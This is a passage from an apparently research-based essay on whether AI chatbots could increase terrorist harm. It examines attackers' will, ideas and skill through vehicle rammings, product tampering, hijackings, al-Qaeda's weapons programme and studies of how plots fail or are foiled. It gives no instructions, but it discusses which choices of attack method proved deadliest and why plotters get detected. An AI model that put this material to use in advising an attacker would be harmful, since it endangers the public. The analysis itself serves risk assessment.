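This objection has limited force for simple attacks. Driving a car into a crowd already looks feasible to anyone who can drive, yet very few people do it. The objection is much stronger for attacks that look impossible to a beginner, because no one knows how many people have considered them and given up. Successful attacks elsewhere could also increase the number of attackers. Jenkins expects occasional spurts in which one attack inspires another.

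Persuasion could also strengthen people's will to attack. Jenkins thinks it is hard to talk unreceptive people into murder from a distance. In his account, online jihadist material reaches people who look for it, and most of them go no further because they can boast and threaten online and then turn off the computer. But he thinks long exposure to hatred and images of violence can make violence less repugnant. He was writing about videos and social media, which cannot answer a particular person's doubts as a chatbot can.

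### Dying or going to prison

After a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, Kevin Drum argued in his Mother Jones article *Suicide Is the Gating Item That Prevents Most Cases of Small-Scale Terror* that small attacks are limited mainly by how few people who want an attack are willing to die or spend their lives in prison for it. Such people are scarce even among jihadists, so organisations save them for large operations.

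Kurzman's account of the September 11 hijackers fits this argument, and so does the case of Taheri-Azar, who expected either death or prison and called the police himself a few minutes after his attack. Drum offers an opinion without data, but the limit he describes would explain why there are few attacks despite many sympathisers and easy methods. It would also explain why the police can have an effect beyond the plots they stop. According to Jenkins, conspiracies stay tiny because would-be jihadists have to be wary that any recruit may be an informant.

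Attackers need to be ready to die only if the attack exposes them. A method that seems to let them kill from a distance and escape could attract people whom a shooting does not, so a count based on shootings and vehicle attacks may underestimate how many people would be willing to use it.

### What attackers want

A person can be willing to attack without wanting to kill as many people as possible. Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists cared more about drawing a large audience than about killing a lot of people. If that is still true, attackers may neglect deadlier methods because they have no use for them, and a chatbot that suggested one would make little difference.

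Schneier offers a version of this view, arguing that ambitious groups pass over small attacks because they want to impress their backers. Drum reports a similar argument from experts whom the journalist Megan McArdle consulted. They add that the famous targets that appeal to recruits and donors tend to be well guarded, so the group does less damage than it could.

The political scientist Max Abrahms doubted that terrorists are motivated mainly by political aims. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), he found that groups which attacked civilians more often than military targets systematically failed to get the policies they wanted. In *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008), he asked why such groups carry on, and listed seven habits that make little sense for people pursuing a political goal. For example, terrorist groups reject generous compromises, fight rivals with identical programmes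 more than their common enemy, and refuse to disband after governments have settled their grievances. He concluded that people take part mainly to form close ties with fellow members.

Chenoweth and colleagues (2009) replied in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that Abrahms had gone too far. They argued that a strategic account can explain the same habits if it includes each group's internal dynamics. Both accounts are about organisations and fit Taheri-Azar badly, since nobody recruited him and he had no comrades. But if Abrahms is right about groups, an AI that let one person do a group's work would remove much of what attracts people to terrorism.

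In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues from terrorists' poor results that killing is not their first priority. In one database, only 35 per cent of terrorist attacks injured anyone. Individuals with little training or preparation have killed dozens of people in a day, yet terrorist organisations with money and years to plan usually do worse, and they favour difficult methods over simple ones. Branwen argues that stupidity might explain this in one group, but not in nearly all of them over centuries. A companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, draws on Abrahms to argue that terrorists actually want companionship and status.

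Branwen's comparison is biased against the terrorists because it sets individuals from a list of the deadliest mass murderers on record against ordinary terrorist attacks, leaving out the many lone attackers who killed one person or none. Attackers may also neglect a method for reasons other than stupidity or preference. If they copy one another, they would overlook the same options for generations, as the ideation explanation predicts. Some researchers also explain vehicle attacks by ideology, and preferences may be part of the reason most groups have avoided biological weapons.

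At least some attackers want to kill as many people as they can. Kurzman thinks there are few Islamist terrorists, but that those who remain would like to kill as many Americans as possible, as dramatically as possible. Taheri-Azar left a letter stating the same aim but killed nobody, so modest ambitions don't explain his failure. A preference for limited violence probably explains much of the behaviour of organisations that depend on recruits, donors and public sympathy, but less of the behaviour of someone who acts alone and has nobody to please.

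### When a few people are enough

A shortage of willing attackers limits the number of attacks, but not how many people each one kills. Al-Qaeda could find only 19 suitable hijackers for September 11, and they killed nearly 3,000 people. The 124 plots Mueller and Stewart studied led to about 100 deaths in 16 years. If one in 100 of those plots had been able to kill 10,000 people (both numbers are invented), the expected toll would have been about 12,400, even with the same number of plotters and the same determination.

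Surely fewer people are willing to do this than to carry out a shooting. More than half of Simi and Windisch's interviewees balked at killing people they saw as innocent, and a larger attack would kill more such people, including many whom the attacker claims to be fighting for. Groups that worry about losing support after a bombing would have more to lose after a catastrophe. These barriers reduce the number of potential attackers but don't eliminate them, and the determined people whom interview studies miss are the most likely to overcome every barrier. A lack of will could prevent a catastrophe on its own only if almost no one were willing, and none of these studies can distinguish zero willing people from a few dozen.

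## Whether attackers lack ideas

Someone who is willing to kill a crowd may still fail to think of an effective way to do it. The main evidence for this view is that some simple methods went unused for decades. Trucks had existed for about a century before terrorists began driving them into crowds in any numbers. Until 1982, anyone in the United States could open a bottle of painkillers in a shop, poison the capsules and put the bottle back on the shelf. That autumn, somebody in the Chicago area put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, killing seven people, and copycat crimes followed almost at once.

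No new technology explains the timing in either case. The simplest explanation is that the people who commit such crimes had not thought of the method until they learned of it from a well-publicised attack. If so, a method could appear in a public report and still be one that hardly anyone who would use it has ever considered, and describing an overlooked weakness in public could do real harm.

If attackers lack ideas, a new idea should raise the total number of attacks or deaths, not only the use of one method. A jump in one method is not enough evidence, because attackers may have switched to it from another method without increasing violence overall.

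### Vehicle attacks before and after Nice

On 14 July 2016 a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd watching fireworks in Nice and killed 86 people. The Counter Extremism Project's *Vehicles as Weapons of Terror* (2025) describes the attack as the start of a worldwide wave of vehicle attacks. *Smashing Into Crowds* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2019) counts 184 attacks from 1964 to September 2019 in which drivers deliberately hit members of the public. The count excludes road rage, car bombs and attacks in war zones.

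| Period | Vehicle attacks | Attacks per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2003 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| 2004–2008 | 19 | 4 | 21 |
| 2009–2013 | 15 | 3 | 52 |
| 2014–September 2019 | 125 | 22 | 320 |

Better records account for part of the rise. The first count by Jenkins and Butterworth (2018) included only 78 attacks. In a longer search a year later, they found many small attacks they had missed, which raised the count for China from three to 28. Old attacks with few casualties are the most likely to still be missing. But a sevenfold rise in the yearly rate is probably too large for gaps in the records to explain.

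The rise also began too early for the Nice attack to have started it. There were 36 attacks in 2017, 35 in 2018 and about 13 in the first nine months of 2019, which leaves roughly 41 for 2014 to 2016. In *'I did my bit'*, Miller and Hayward (2019) built a separate database of 125 attacks between 1999 and 2017 and found that the first surge came in Israel and the West Bank in 2015. The Nice attack may have helped spread the method to Europe and North America. Western cities had 32 vehicle attacks in 2017, compared with ten in Jerusalem and the West Bank.

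Jenkins and Butterworth also see imitation in the clustering of attacks. In 2018 there were three separate runs of five attacks, each within 20 days. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If 35 attacks fell at random through a year, about one in eight of the 31 sequences of five consecutive attacks would fit within 20 days. Chance alone would therefore produce about four such runs, some overlapping.

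The variety of attackers is better evidence. Jihadists carried out only 10 per cent of the 184 attacks, while people described by the press or the courts as mentally unstable carried out 49 per cent. Palestinians, right-wing extremists and men with private grudges also used vehicles. An idea that spreads through the news explains this mix more easily than any single ideology does.

However, the news can spread a motive along with a method. Miller and Hayward describe Darren Osborne, who drove a rented van into Muslims outside a London mosque in June 2017, killing one. He had no history of extremism, but recent jihadist attacks, two of them with vehicles, had affected him deeply, and he said he was taking revenge for the London Bridge attack. In the formula, publicity raised both N (willing people) and q (the choice of method).

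It is harder to establish whether total violence rose. In Israel, much of the change looks like a switch of method. Palestinians carried out hundreds of bombings during the uprising of 2000 to 2005 but only one vehicle attack. Israel then built a barrier that made it harder to smuggle explosives, and vehicle attacks later became common. But Miller and Hayward cite a study of 62 vehicle attacks by lone Palestinians in which only 14.5 per cent of the drivers had taken part in terrorism before. Since most were newcomers, at least some of their attacks probably added to the total.

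In the West, the idea of using vehicles may have affected the number of deaths more than the number of attacks. In 2014 an ISIS spokesman told followers to use bombs or guns, and suggested rocks, knives and cars as substitutes for those who had neither. In 2016, terrorists killed 99 people in Western countries with vehicles, nearly all of them in Nice and at a Christmas market in Berlin, and seven with knives. If the drivers in Nice and Berlin would otherwise have used knives, the idea of using a vehicle led to dozens more deaths without saving them any effort.

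The number of attacks since Nice also limits how much a shortage of ideas could have mattered. Almost everyone who follows the news now knows about vehicle ramming, yet the busiest year in the database had 36 attacks worldwide. The spread of the idea can therefore explain at most a rise from three attacks a year to 36, and probably less, since ISIS was recruiting and records were improving at the same time. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) reports 27 attacks in the nine months to July 2025, the same yearly rate as in 2017. Something other than a lack of ideas keeps the number low, most plausibly a lack of will.

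### Poisoned capsules and hijacked aircraft

Product tampering clearly increased after the Tylenol deaths, although the size of the increase is uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration received 270 reports of suspected tampering in the following month, as frightened customers began to notice odd-looking pills, but it judged only 36 genuine. Nobody had kept a comparable count before, and tampering became a specific federal crime only in 1983.

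Some copycats may have wanted a new method for a familiar crime. In 1986 Stella Nickell, of Washington state, poisoned her husband with cyanide in Excedrin capsules to collect his life insurance. She also put poisoned bottles in shops to make his death look random, and one of them killed a stranger. She might have killed her husband without the Tylenol case, but the second death came from the copied idea. We can't tell from crime totals how common such cases were, because the United States had about 21,000 murders in 1982 and a few more poisonings would not have visibly changed the total.

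The capsule case is still the best support for the view that attackers lack ideas. The method needed little skill and had been available for years, yet imitators appeared within weeks of the first case, too soon for a new ideology or kind of recruitment to explain them. Manufacturers then added tamper-resistant seals and replaced many capsules with tablets, which reduced the opportunity as more people learned of it.

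Hijacking spread on a much larger scale. Jenkins and Butterworth count 28 hijackings worldwide in 1968, 84 in 1969 and 303 in the five years to 1972. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (Landes, 1978) reports 19 attempts outside the United States between 1961 and 1967, 174 in the next five years and 56 after that.

Most of these hijackings were probably new crimes rather than substitutes for others. Many hijackers wanted to reach another country, and few other crimes would have taken them there. The journalist Brendan Koerner, whom Miller and Hayward quote, describes hijackers who claimed a fashionable cause but were in personal trouble. Many said in prison that news footage of stolen aircraft had got them interested in hijacking. One demanded $1.5 million because he was tired of feeling worthless.

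But the idea of hijacking predated 1968, as the earlier attempts show. The first hijackers of the wave demonstrated that it worked. None of the 225 people who hijacked aircraft in 1968 and 1969 died in the attempt, and governments often gave them asylum or quietly released them. The sociologist Robert Holden found in 1986 that successful hijackings in the United States led to further attempts, while failed ones had no detectable effect. *Testing a Rational Choice Model* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) similarly found, using data on 828 hijackings around the world, that a cluster of hijackings raised the rate of new attempts only if those in the cluster had succeeded.

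If people had needed only the idea, they could have got it from news of a failed hijacking too. The finding fits the rational choice perspective better, because a success changes what others expect to gain and risk. The end of the wave also supports this explanation. In 1972, 18 per cent of hijackers died, and in January 1973 American airports began screening every passenger. Hijackings then fell steeply, although people still knew how to attempt one.

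The same reasoning may explain why vehicle attacks never multiplied as hijackings did. In Jenkins and Butterworth's records, 96 of the 350 people who took part in vehicle attacks died (27 per cent), and most of the others could expect a long prison sentence. Also, most hijackers of that era did not want to kill their passengers, so the number of hijackings is weak evidence of how many people would copy a massacre.

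### What al-Qaeda noticed

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes two ways an idea can cause harm even without instructions. An idea hazard is a risk that arises when a general idea spreads, even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea that is already "known".

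The argument for the attention hazard is that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm to find the few that would serve his purpose. If defenders talk constantly about one of them, they narrow his search. The better they are at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more their discussions help him. Trying to suppress a discussion can also help him, because it suggests that the idea is valuable.

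In an unusually direct example, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief in April 1999 about chemical and biological weapons, saying that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He added that the enemy had done so by repeatedly voicing concern that such weapons were easy to make from available materials. The journalist Alan Cullison found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul, and René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote it at length in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program*.

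He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, who held up a bag of sugar on television in November 1997 to show how little anthrax could devastate Washington. Investigators reportedly found a photograph of that appearance in Afghanistan.

Other accounts give different origins for al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction. George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, dated it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may have turned the group towards biological weapons. Osama bin Laden had already called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and the group had a committee for them. At most, then, American warnings directed an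 existing ambition towards a particular kind of weapon, which is still an attention hazard.

The warnings also misled al-Qaeda, because the weapons were much harder to make than al-Zawahiri had thought. He and the military chief began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first microbiologist never obtained a dangerous strain of anthrax, al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000, and the American invasion of Afghanistan disrupted the work a year later. Al-Qaeda had the idea and wanted to use it, but killed nobody with these weapons because it could not carry the idea out. The group might have done more damage by spending the money on explosives, although the sums were so small that the diversion can hardly have mattered.

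### How terrorists innovate

Psychologists call creativity used to harm others malevolent creativity. GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, separates the creative step, which produces something new, from innovation, which finds a practical use for it. The creative step is ideation, and much of innovation is execution.

Most terrorists rarely need new ideas or new skills to carry them out. According to Jenkins and Butterworth, the basic repertoire of bombings, armed assaults, assassinations and hostage-taking has barely changed since the early 1970s. One explanation they give is that unprotected targets are practically unlimited, so a group whose usual methods still work has little reason to look for others. Adam Dolnik's *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (2007) also describes terrorist groups as conservative in their methods, with exceptions that combine unusual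 ambitions with resources and an openness to new technology.

The best known of those few exceptions include the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, all of which recruited university graduates and looked for people with particular training. These recruits could supply both ideas and skill, so it is hard to attribute what the groups did to either one alone.

*Malevolent Creativity in Terrorist Organizations* (Gill, Horgan and colleagues, 2013) notes that terrorist groups both imitate and innovate, and that researchers have studied the imitation far more closely. It proposes a framework for asking which traits make an organisation more creative. *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* (Logan, Ligon and Derrick, 2019) analysed a sample of attacks and found three separate dimensions, which are roughly how unusual an attack is (novelty), how well it suits its purpose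 (relevance) and how skilfully the attackers put it together (elegance). Each was associated with different features of an attack, so an unusual attack is not necessarily an effective one. A follow-up, *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks* (Logan, Damadzic and colleagues, 2021), examined how weapons, targets and pressures inside and outside a group limit innovation.

New techniques usually grow out of old ones. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's *How Terror Evolves* (2020) traces how people fleeing their countries, criminals and political groups each adapted what earlier hijackers had done. In November 1972, three fugitives who had hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49 threatened to crash it into a nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Jenkins and Butterworth see this threat as the embryo of the idea behind September 11. If so, the idea was public for 29 years before anyone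 carried it out on that scale, and al-Qaeda still had to find men willing to die and train some of them to fly.

Rare innovations can matter more than their number suggests, because a few attacks cause most of the deaths. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Atran (2006) attributes that failure to intelligence agencies, which study frequent and recent events and so miss unprecedented ones. Atran argues that the attackers had been using new methods to great effect. A shortage of ideas could therefore greatly affect the worst attack in a generation even if it has little effect on how many attacks happen each year.

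### Why known methods lay unused

People had described the simple methods long before attackers took them up. Some who followed the debate remember commentators asking, between 2001 and 2005, why terrorists were not shooting shoppers, stabbing people or driving into pedestrians. Attackers still did not take up these methods. In 2006 the militants' manual listed vehicle attacks, and Taheri-Azar's attack made the news. If attackers had lacked only the idea, any of these should have been enough to prompt them to use the methods.

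Few militants read newspaper columns, and an idea that seems obvious once stated may never occur to a particular person. But in 2010 *Inspire*, the English-language magazine of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, urged its readers to use vehicles as weapons. The article was aimed at people who might act on it, and the press publicised it widely. Jenkins and Butterworth's database lists no clearly jihadist vehicle attack for the next 55 months. Miller and Hayward explain this partly by the article's small readership, since fewer than 1,000 British internet addresses downloaded it. Later issues, which did not discuss the method, had nearly 55,000 British downloads in three months.

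Some of the delay may be due to what terrorist groups wanted. The groups of the 1960s and 1970s saw guns and bombs as the legitimate weapons of revolution, and Jenkins and Butterworth think that running down pedestrians would have lost them supporters. Al-Qaeda may have found such attacks too small to be worth a follower's life. ISIS had fewer scruples and recruited differently, appealing online to strangers it had never trained. A car suited them because they could already drive, although one recruit to a failed plot could not. ISIS also attracted tens of thousands of people, and having so many more supporters should make every kind of attack more common.

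This explains the timing of the jihadist attacks better than a sudden discovery does. It does not explain the attacks by Palestinians, who had occasionally attempted them since 1991, or those by the many drivers who were not acting for any cause. The appeals themselves also achieved little. ISIS's 2014 call for vehicle attacks drew hardly any response, and its detailed article about them came out in November 2016, four months after Nice. Fifteen more jihadist vehicle attacks followed Nice. ISIS's writers may have copied the attack as much as its followers did.

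A third possibility is that people imitate successes rather than ideas. The hijacking research supports this directly, and the vehicle attacks fit it, because years of articles inspired less imitation than one televised massacre. The Nice attack showed that one man without a gang or a bomb could kill dozens of people and become known around the world. Someone who had already thought of using a car would have learned from it about the chances of success and the reward. Israeli officials who traced the internet activity of Palestinian vehicle attackers concluded that the attackers had the idea well before they acted. Nobody knows how many other people had the same idea and dropped it.

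A successful attack could also make people more willing to attack by any method. Hamilton and Hamilton (1983), in *Dynamics of terrorism*, fitted models of contagion to international terrorism in 16 countries between 1968 and 1978. They found some evidence that terrorist acts incite further violence, and that this spread is harder to reverse in democratic, richer and better-educated societies. If so, the rise in one method after a famous attack would partly reflect greater willingness to attack, and a researcher who looked only at vehicle attacks would mistake that part for the effect of an idea.

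### Inventing, noticing and choosing

Much of the disagreement comes from using "idea" for three different things: inventing a method nobody has used, realizing that one could use a method already on record, and choosing well among the methods one has noticed. Choosing well means picking a method that suits the attacker's aims, his abilities and the people he could reach.

Attackers rarely invent new methods, but this has probably prevented few ordinary attacks. A bus driver in Taipei ran down pedestrians in 1964, and a young woman in Prague drove a truck into people at a tram stop in 1973, killing eight. Terrorists who used vehicles decades later did not need to invent the method. Invention could matter more for a catastrophe, because there may be no earlier case to copy. Past attacks offer almost no evidence on whether it does.

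Attackers have sometimes failed to notice a possible method. The clearest examples are the Tylenol copycats and al-Zawahiri's message, although the message concerns a weapon that al-Qaeda could not make. The evidence from vehicle attacks is mixed, since they spread quickly after famous attacks but hardly at all after published suggestions. Once a method has been in the news everywhere, noticing it is no longer an obstacle.

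Good choices of method seem to be scarcer than ideas or the ability to carry them out, at least among people who act alone. In Jenkins and Butterworth's database of vehicle attacks, 5 per cent of the attacks caused 29 per cent of the deaths, and the two believe those attacks were planned in advance. The average vehicle attack in the United States killed fewer than one person. Al-Qaeda chose a weapon far beyond its budget, and Taheri-Azar settled on a car after small obstacles had put him off other plans. But a poor choice can have several causes. Many of the drivers acted on impulse or in a psychotic state, others may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible, and some knew of a deadlier method but could not have carried it out.

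A chatbot that only listed famous methods would add little for someone who has already seen them on television. Hunter and Elson, in *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity*, have begun to study how people use AI tools to produce new harmful ideas, but advice on choosing among old ones could matter more. That advice would matter only if the person receiving it were calm enough to follow it, wanted a high death toll and could do what it requires.

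## Whether attackers lack skill: guns, vehicles and bombs

Attackers need the skill to carry out the method they choose, and some methods take much more skill than others. Most adults can already drive a car. Shooting takes some practice, and bomb-making takes enough knowledge and care that most amateurs get it wrong. If skill were the only constraint on attackers, bombings would often fail, and attacks with cars and knives would be common.

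### Manuals and practice

Education alone does not make a capable attacker. The political scientist Michael Kenney contrasts the doctors whose car bombs failed in London and Glasgow in 2007 with the men who bombed London's Underground and a bus in 2005, whom he describes as petty criminals. The 2005 attack killed 56 people, including the four bombers.

Kenney explains the contrast with two Greek words in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice Journal, 2010). Techne is technical knowledge that someone can write down in explicit steps. It is the same everywhere, so a recruit can learn it from a manual or at a training camp. Mētis is practical cunning, which people learn by doing and which varies from place to place. It includes tacit knowledge of a craft and street smarts, such as knowing how to live in a foreign city without attracting attention.

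Kenney interviewed militants and dozens of police and intelligence officials during five months in Britain and Spain, and also drew on court documents. In one of his cases, the September 11 attacks, al-Qaeda first chose Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar as pilots. Both had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, but in California they needed help even to rent an apartment, and they failed to learn English or to fly. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years and already spoke English. In Madrid, where bombs on commuter trains killed 191 people in 2004, many of the plotters were long-time residents, and several had dealt drugs. The plotters got their explosives through criminal contacts.

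Militants have to practise to gain mētis, or practical skill, but practising may draw the attention of neighbours and the police. Some trainers therefore keep practice to a minimum, so their recruits leave with little experience and make mistakes that give them away.

Online manuals do not solve this problem. Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) concludes that the internet is good at spreading ideology and abstract technical knowledge (techne) but not particularly useful for passing on practical know-how. His earlier fieldwork report, *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), found that militants had learned mostly from hands-on training by other militants.

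These cases illustrate the distinction but are weak evidence for it. Kenney infers mētis largely from how an attack went, which makes it easy to assume that successful attackers had it and failed ones didn't. The doctors also lived in Britain, so local knowledge does not obviously distinguish them from the 2005 bombers. Two of those bombers had trained in Pakistan, which may be why their attack succeeded and the doctors' failed.

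Education may still help with some tasks. The economists Efraim Benmelech and Claude Berrebi found that Palestinian organisations sent better-educated suicide bombers to more important targets, and that these bombers failed less often. This fits Kenney's account if the organisation supplied the bomb and the bomber only had to deliver it. Schooling might help someone follow a plan and adapt to surprises without teaching them to make explosives. But the organisers chose whom to send where, so the better-educated bombers may have failed less often partly because of other qualities the organisers noticed, such as calm or reliability.

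Later evidence complicates Kenney's conclusion about the internet. Kenney studied militants who could still find a trainer, but people who act alone often have only a manual. *Lone Actor Terrorism and the Internet* (Gill, 2019) reports that 81.6 per cent of attackers, apparently in a sample of 49 who acted alone, had learned from online sources, while only 16.3 per cent had received hands-on training. Online material had become the usual way for such people to learn, but the figures do not measure how well they learned.

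American cases suggest that the manual was a poor substitute. *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet* (Mueller and Stewart, 2015) reviewed 61 cases since September 11 of Islamist extremists targeting the United States. Some plotters looked for bomb-making instructions online, but only the two brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 built bombs that worked. Their bombs killed three people, and shootings caused the other 16 deaths in the 61 cases.

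Mueller and Stewart blame both the many errors in the manuals and the limits of written instruction. They cite the political scientist David Benson, who points out that a person can have correct information and still be unable to use it. Many people cannot cook a dish properly from an online recipe, and nobody suggests training surgeons or welders entirely from the web. Learners often need an instructor who can respond to what they are doing. A web page cannot do this, so the failure of manuals is weak evidence that an AI model, which can answer questions, would fail too.

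### How plots end

Attacks that go ahead are poor evidence about plots that come to nothing. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson, 2017) covers both, with 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. In the report, a plot is completed if the plotters carry it through to the last stage, whatever its effect, and successful if the planned violence takes place, however many people die. It fails if the plotters make a technical mistake or change their minds. It is foiled if someone else intervenes, such as a relative, a member of the public or the police. A plot can be partly successful, partly failed and partly foiled.

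| Outcome | Plots |
|---|---|
| Fully successful | 15 |
| Partly successful, partly foiled | 7 |
| Partly successful, partly failed | 1 |
| Partly successful, partly failed and partly foiled | 2 |
| Failed without intervention | 6 |
| Both failed and foiled | 7 |
| Foiled only | 83 |

Other people therefore foiled 99 of the plots at least in part, while the plotters' own mistakes or second thoughts contributed to the outcome of only 16. The main reason was surveillance in 36 per cent of the foiled plots, an informant in 29 per cent, and a tip from the community or family in 17 per cent. The same project also covered plots in the European Union, other NATO countries, Australia and New Zealand, and START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* reports that surveillance was the most common way of stopping plots there too.

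Detection looks like a much bigger obstacle than incompetence. If no plotter had made a mistake or lost heart, only six more plots would have had some success, raising the total from 25 to 31. If nobody had intervened, as many as 83 more might have succeeded.

But most of the foiled plots ended too early to test the plotters' skill. Of the 114 whose progress START knows, 72 never reached the point of carrying out the attack, and 46 of those ended before the plotters had laid out a plan. Many would surely have failed even if the police had not intervened. START also counts a plot as a failure if the plotters changed their minds, so the figure for failures does not measure skill alone.

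Comparing plots by weapon partly tests whether attackers lack skill. Almost half of the 121 plots involved explosives, and almost a third were armed assaults. Bombings were more common among the foiled plots and armed assaults among the successful ones, as one would expect if skill matters. But bomb plots take longer and require suspicious purchases, so they would be easier to detect even if every plotter were an expert. Undercover officers have also supplied some plotters with fake bombs, which probably exaggerates the difference.

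### Plots with an informant inside

The authorities discovered 61 of the plots when the plotters first told someone what they intended, and let 12 of these run to the final stage. In most of the 12, undercover officers supplied weapons that did not work, then waited for the plotter to collect them or try to set off what he believed was a bomb.

In *An Exaggerated Threat* (Cato Unbound, 2012), the political scientist Risa Brooks counts 18 American plots between September 2001 and December 2010 that reached some degree of readiness. In 12 of them, an informant or undercover agent was involved before the plotters had identified a target or looked for weapons. Brooks argues that some of the plots might never have gone beyond talk without that company and help.

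Mueller and Stewart's cases include several like this. In New York in 2004, a loud-mouthed jihadist and a friend with schizophrenia attracted an informant, who helped them plan to bomb a subway station. In Albany the same year, two men did little more than help fund a plot that an informant had devised. In 11 other cases, people looked for like-minded contacts or accomplices through chat rooms and social media, and usually ended up in contact with the FBI.

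The stings roughly test what happens when someone else removes the difficulties of execution. Some people went as far as trying to set off a bomb once they had a weapon, a plan and an encouraging companion. This suggests that their resolve depended partly on help, and that better help could raise both r, the share who persist, and s, the share of attempts that succeed.

The experiment has flaws. The FBI chose its targets because they already seemed dangerous, and nobody knows how many of the people it approached refused. An agent who befriends a lonely man and hands him a bomb also provides much more than advice. The plotter never has to build or buy anything, so a sting can show that he was willing, but not that coaching could have made him capable of an attack.

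### Mistakes and detection

Technical failure and detection both lower the share of attempts that succeed, but reducing them would take different kinds of help. A plotter whose bomb does not work needs someone to find the fault, while one the police are watching needs to be more discreet or to do without the people and purchases that would give him away. An AI model could be good at finding faults and still do nothing to keep its user hidden.

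Trouble building a bomb often leads to detection. Najibullah Zazi, whom al-Qaeda recruited in Pakistan to bomb the New York transit system, had explosives training and nine pages of notes but still could not get the bomb to work. In 2009 he sent several increasingly urgent requests for help to an address that intelligence agencies had long been watching. Many considered Ramzi Yousef, the main figure behind the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a master of explosives, but a mistake exposed him too. While he was working on a later plot, a small fire in his apartment brought the police, who found his plans on a laptop.

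Reliable technical advice might have kept someone in Zazi's position from being detected as well as from failing, because he would not have needed to contact al-Qaeda. The same holds for people who look for accomplices and find an informant. But an AI company can monitor conversations with its models, so asking a chatbot for help can also expose a plotter.

Advice on secrecy would probably make less difference. Jihadists have had detailed handbooks on secure communication for many years, yet Mueller and Stewart describe many of them as careless or naive. Some plotters advertised their views online, and Zazi's group used a code word that the authorities already knew. If plotters ignore the advice they have, more of it won't help much. A system that handled security for them might help, though it could not stop them from boasting to their friends.

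Computers have not replaced the practical work of organising an attack either. Mueller and Stewart found only one case in which plotters tried to organise almost everything online. A lecturer in Beirut and seven people he had met on the internet planned to bomb a commuter train under the Hudson River. The conspirators never met in person, none reached the United States, and Lebanese police arrested the lecturer in 2006.

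### People who act alone

A lone attacker has fewer people who might betray him, but nobody to supply the skills he lacks. START classes only 14 per cent of the American plots as the work of true "lone wolves", who had no outside guidance and met nobody they believed shared their cause. When START included doubtful cases, 63 per cent of lone wolves had some success, compared with 21 per cent of all plots.

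The gap comes partly from how START defines a lone wolf. A man who meets an undercover agent and takes him for a fellow jihadist no longer counts as one, so the category excludes most people caught in stings. The comparison therefore overstates the advantage of working alone.

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined the behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no common profile. Most of the attacks were not sudden or impulsive, and other people generally knew about the attacker's grievance, extremist views or intention to use violence. In 64 per cent of cases, family or friends knew that the attacker intended to engage in terrorism.

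*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) examined 55 cases from Europe and North America in more detail, most from Gill and colleagues' dataset. The researchers coded 198 variables for each person, using press reports, biographies, court papers and, for five Dutch cases, police files and interviews with investigators. About three-quarters of the 55 had carried out an attack, and police arrested the rest at an advanced stage of preparation.

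| Behaviour | Share of the 55 | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Took measures to keep the plot secret | 26% | 18% |
| Told others of their extremist convictions | 86% | 7% |
| Led others to suspect potentially violent activity | 58% | 7% |
| Revealed a specific intention | 26% | 7% |
| Had military or paramilitary training | 15% | 7% |
| Took firearms training | 35% | 29% |
| Practised shooting alone | 33% | 33% |

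Schuurman and colleagues were most surprised by how rarely these people tried to keep their plots secret. Even someone who expects to die in the attack has to avoid discovery beforehand. Schuurman and colleagues attribute the lapses to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy. Advice could remedy inexperience but would do little about the desire for infamy. The authorities already suspected 27 per cent of the 55 of involvement in terrorism while they were preparing, yet many still managed to attack.

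Weapons skills were limited too. Firearms were the most common choice, at 62 per cent, and 44 per cent tried to make explosive devices. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that limited weapons expertise may explain why lone attackers kill fewer people than groups do. That is plausible, but so much information on training and practice is missing that the true shares of attackers who trained or practised could be roughly twice as high.

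Even these isolated, unskilled attackers often had some access to people who could help. Sixty-two per cent had contact with other radicals or extremists, and 29 per cent received help with preparation, ranging from a place to hide afterwards to guidance on making weapons.

The sample probably exaggerates how visible lone attackers are. Schuurman and colleagues selected the cases with the most information about planning, and attackers who talk freely leave more information behind. Most of the cases also date from before 2011. Schuurman and colleagues acknowledge that the few who are careful may be the most dangerous and the hardest to find. They give the example of Anders Breivik, who planned for a long time and hid it well before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011.

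### Who makes an attempt

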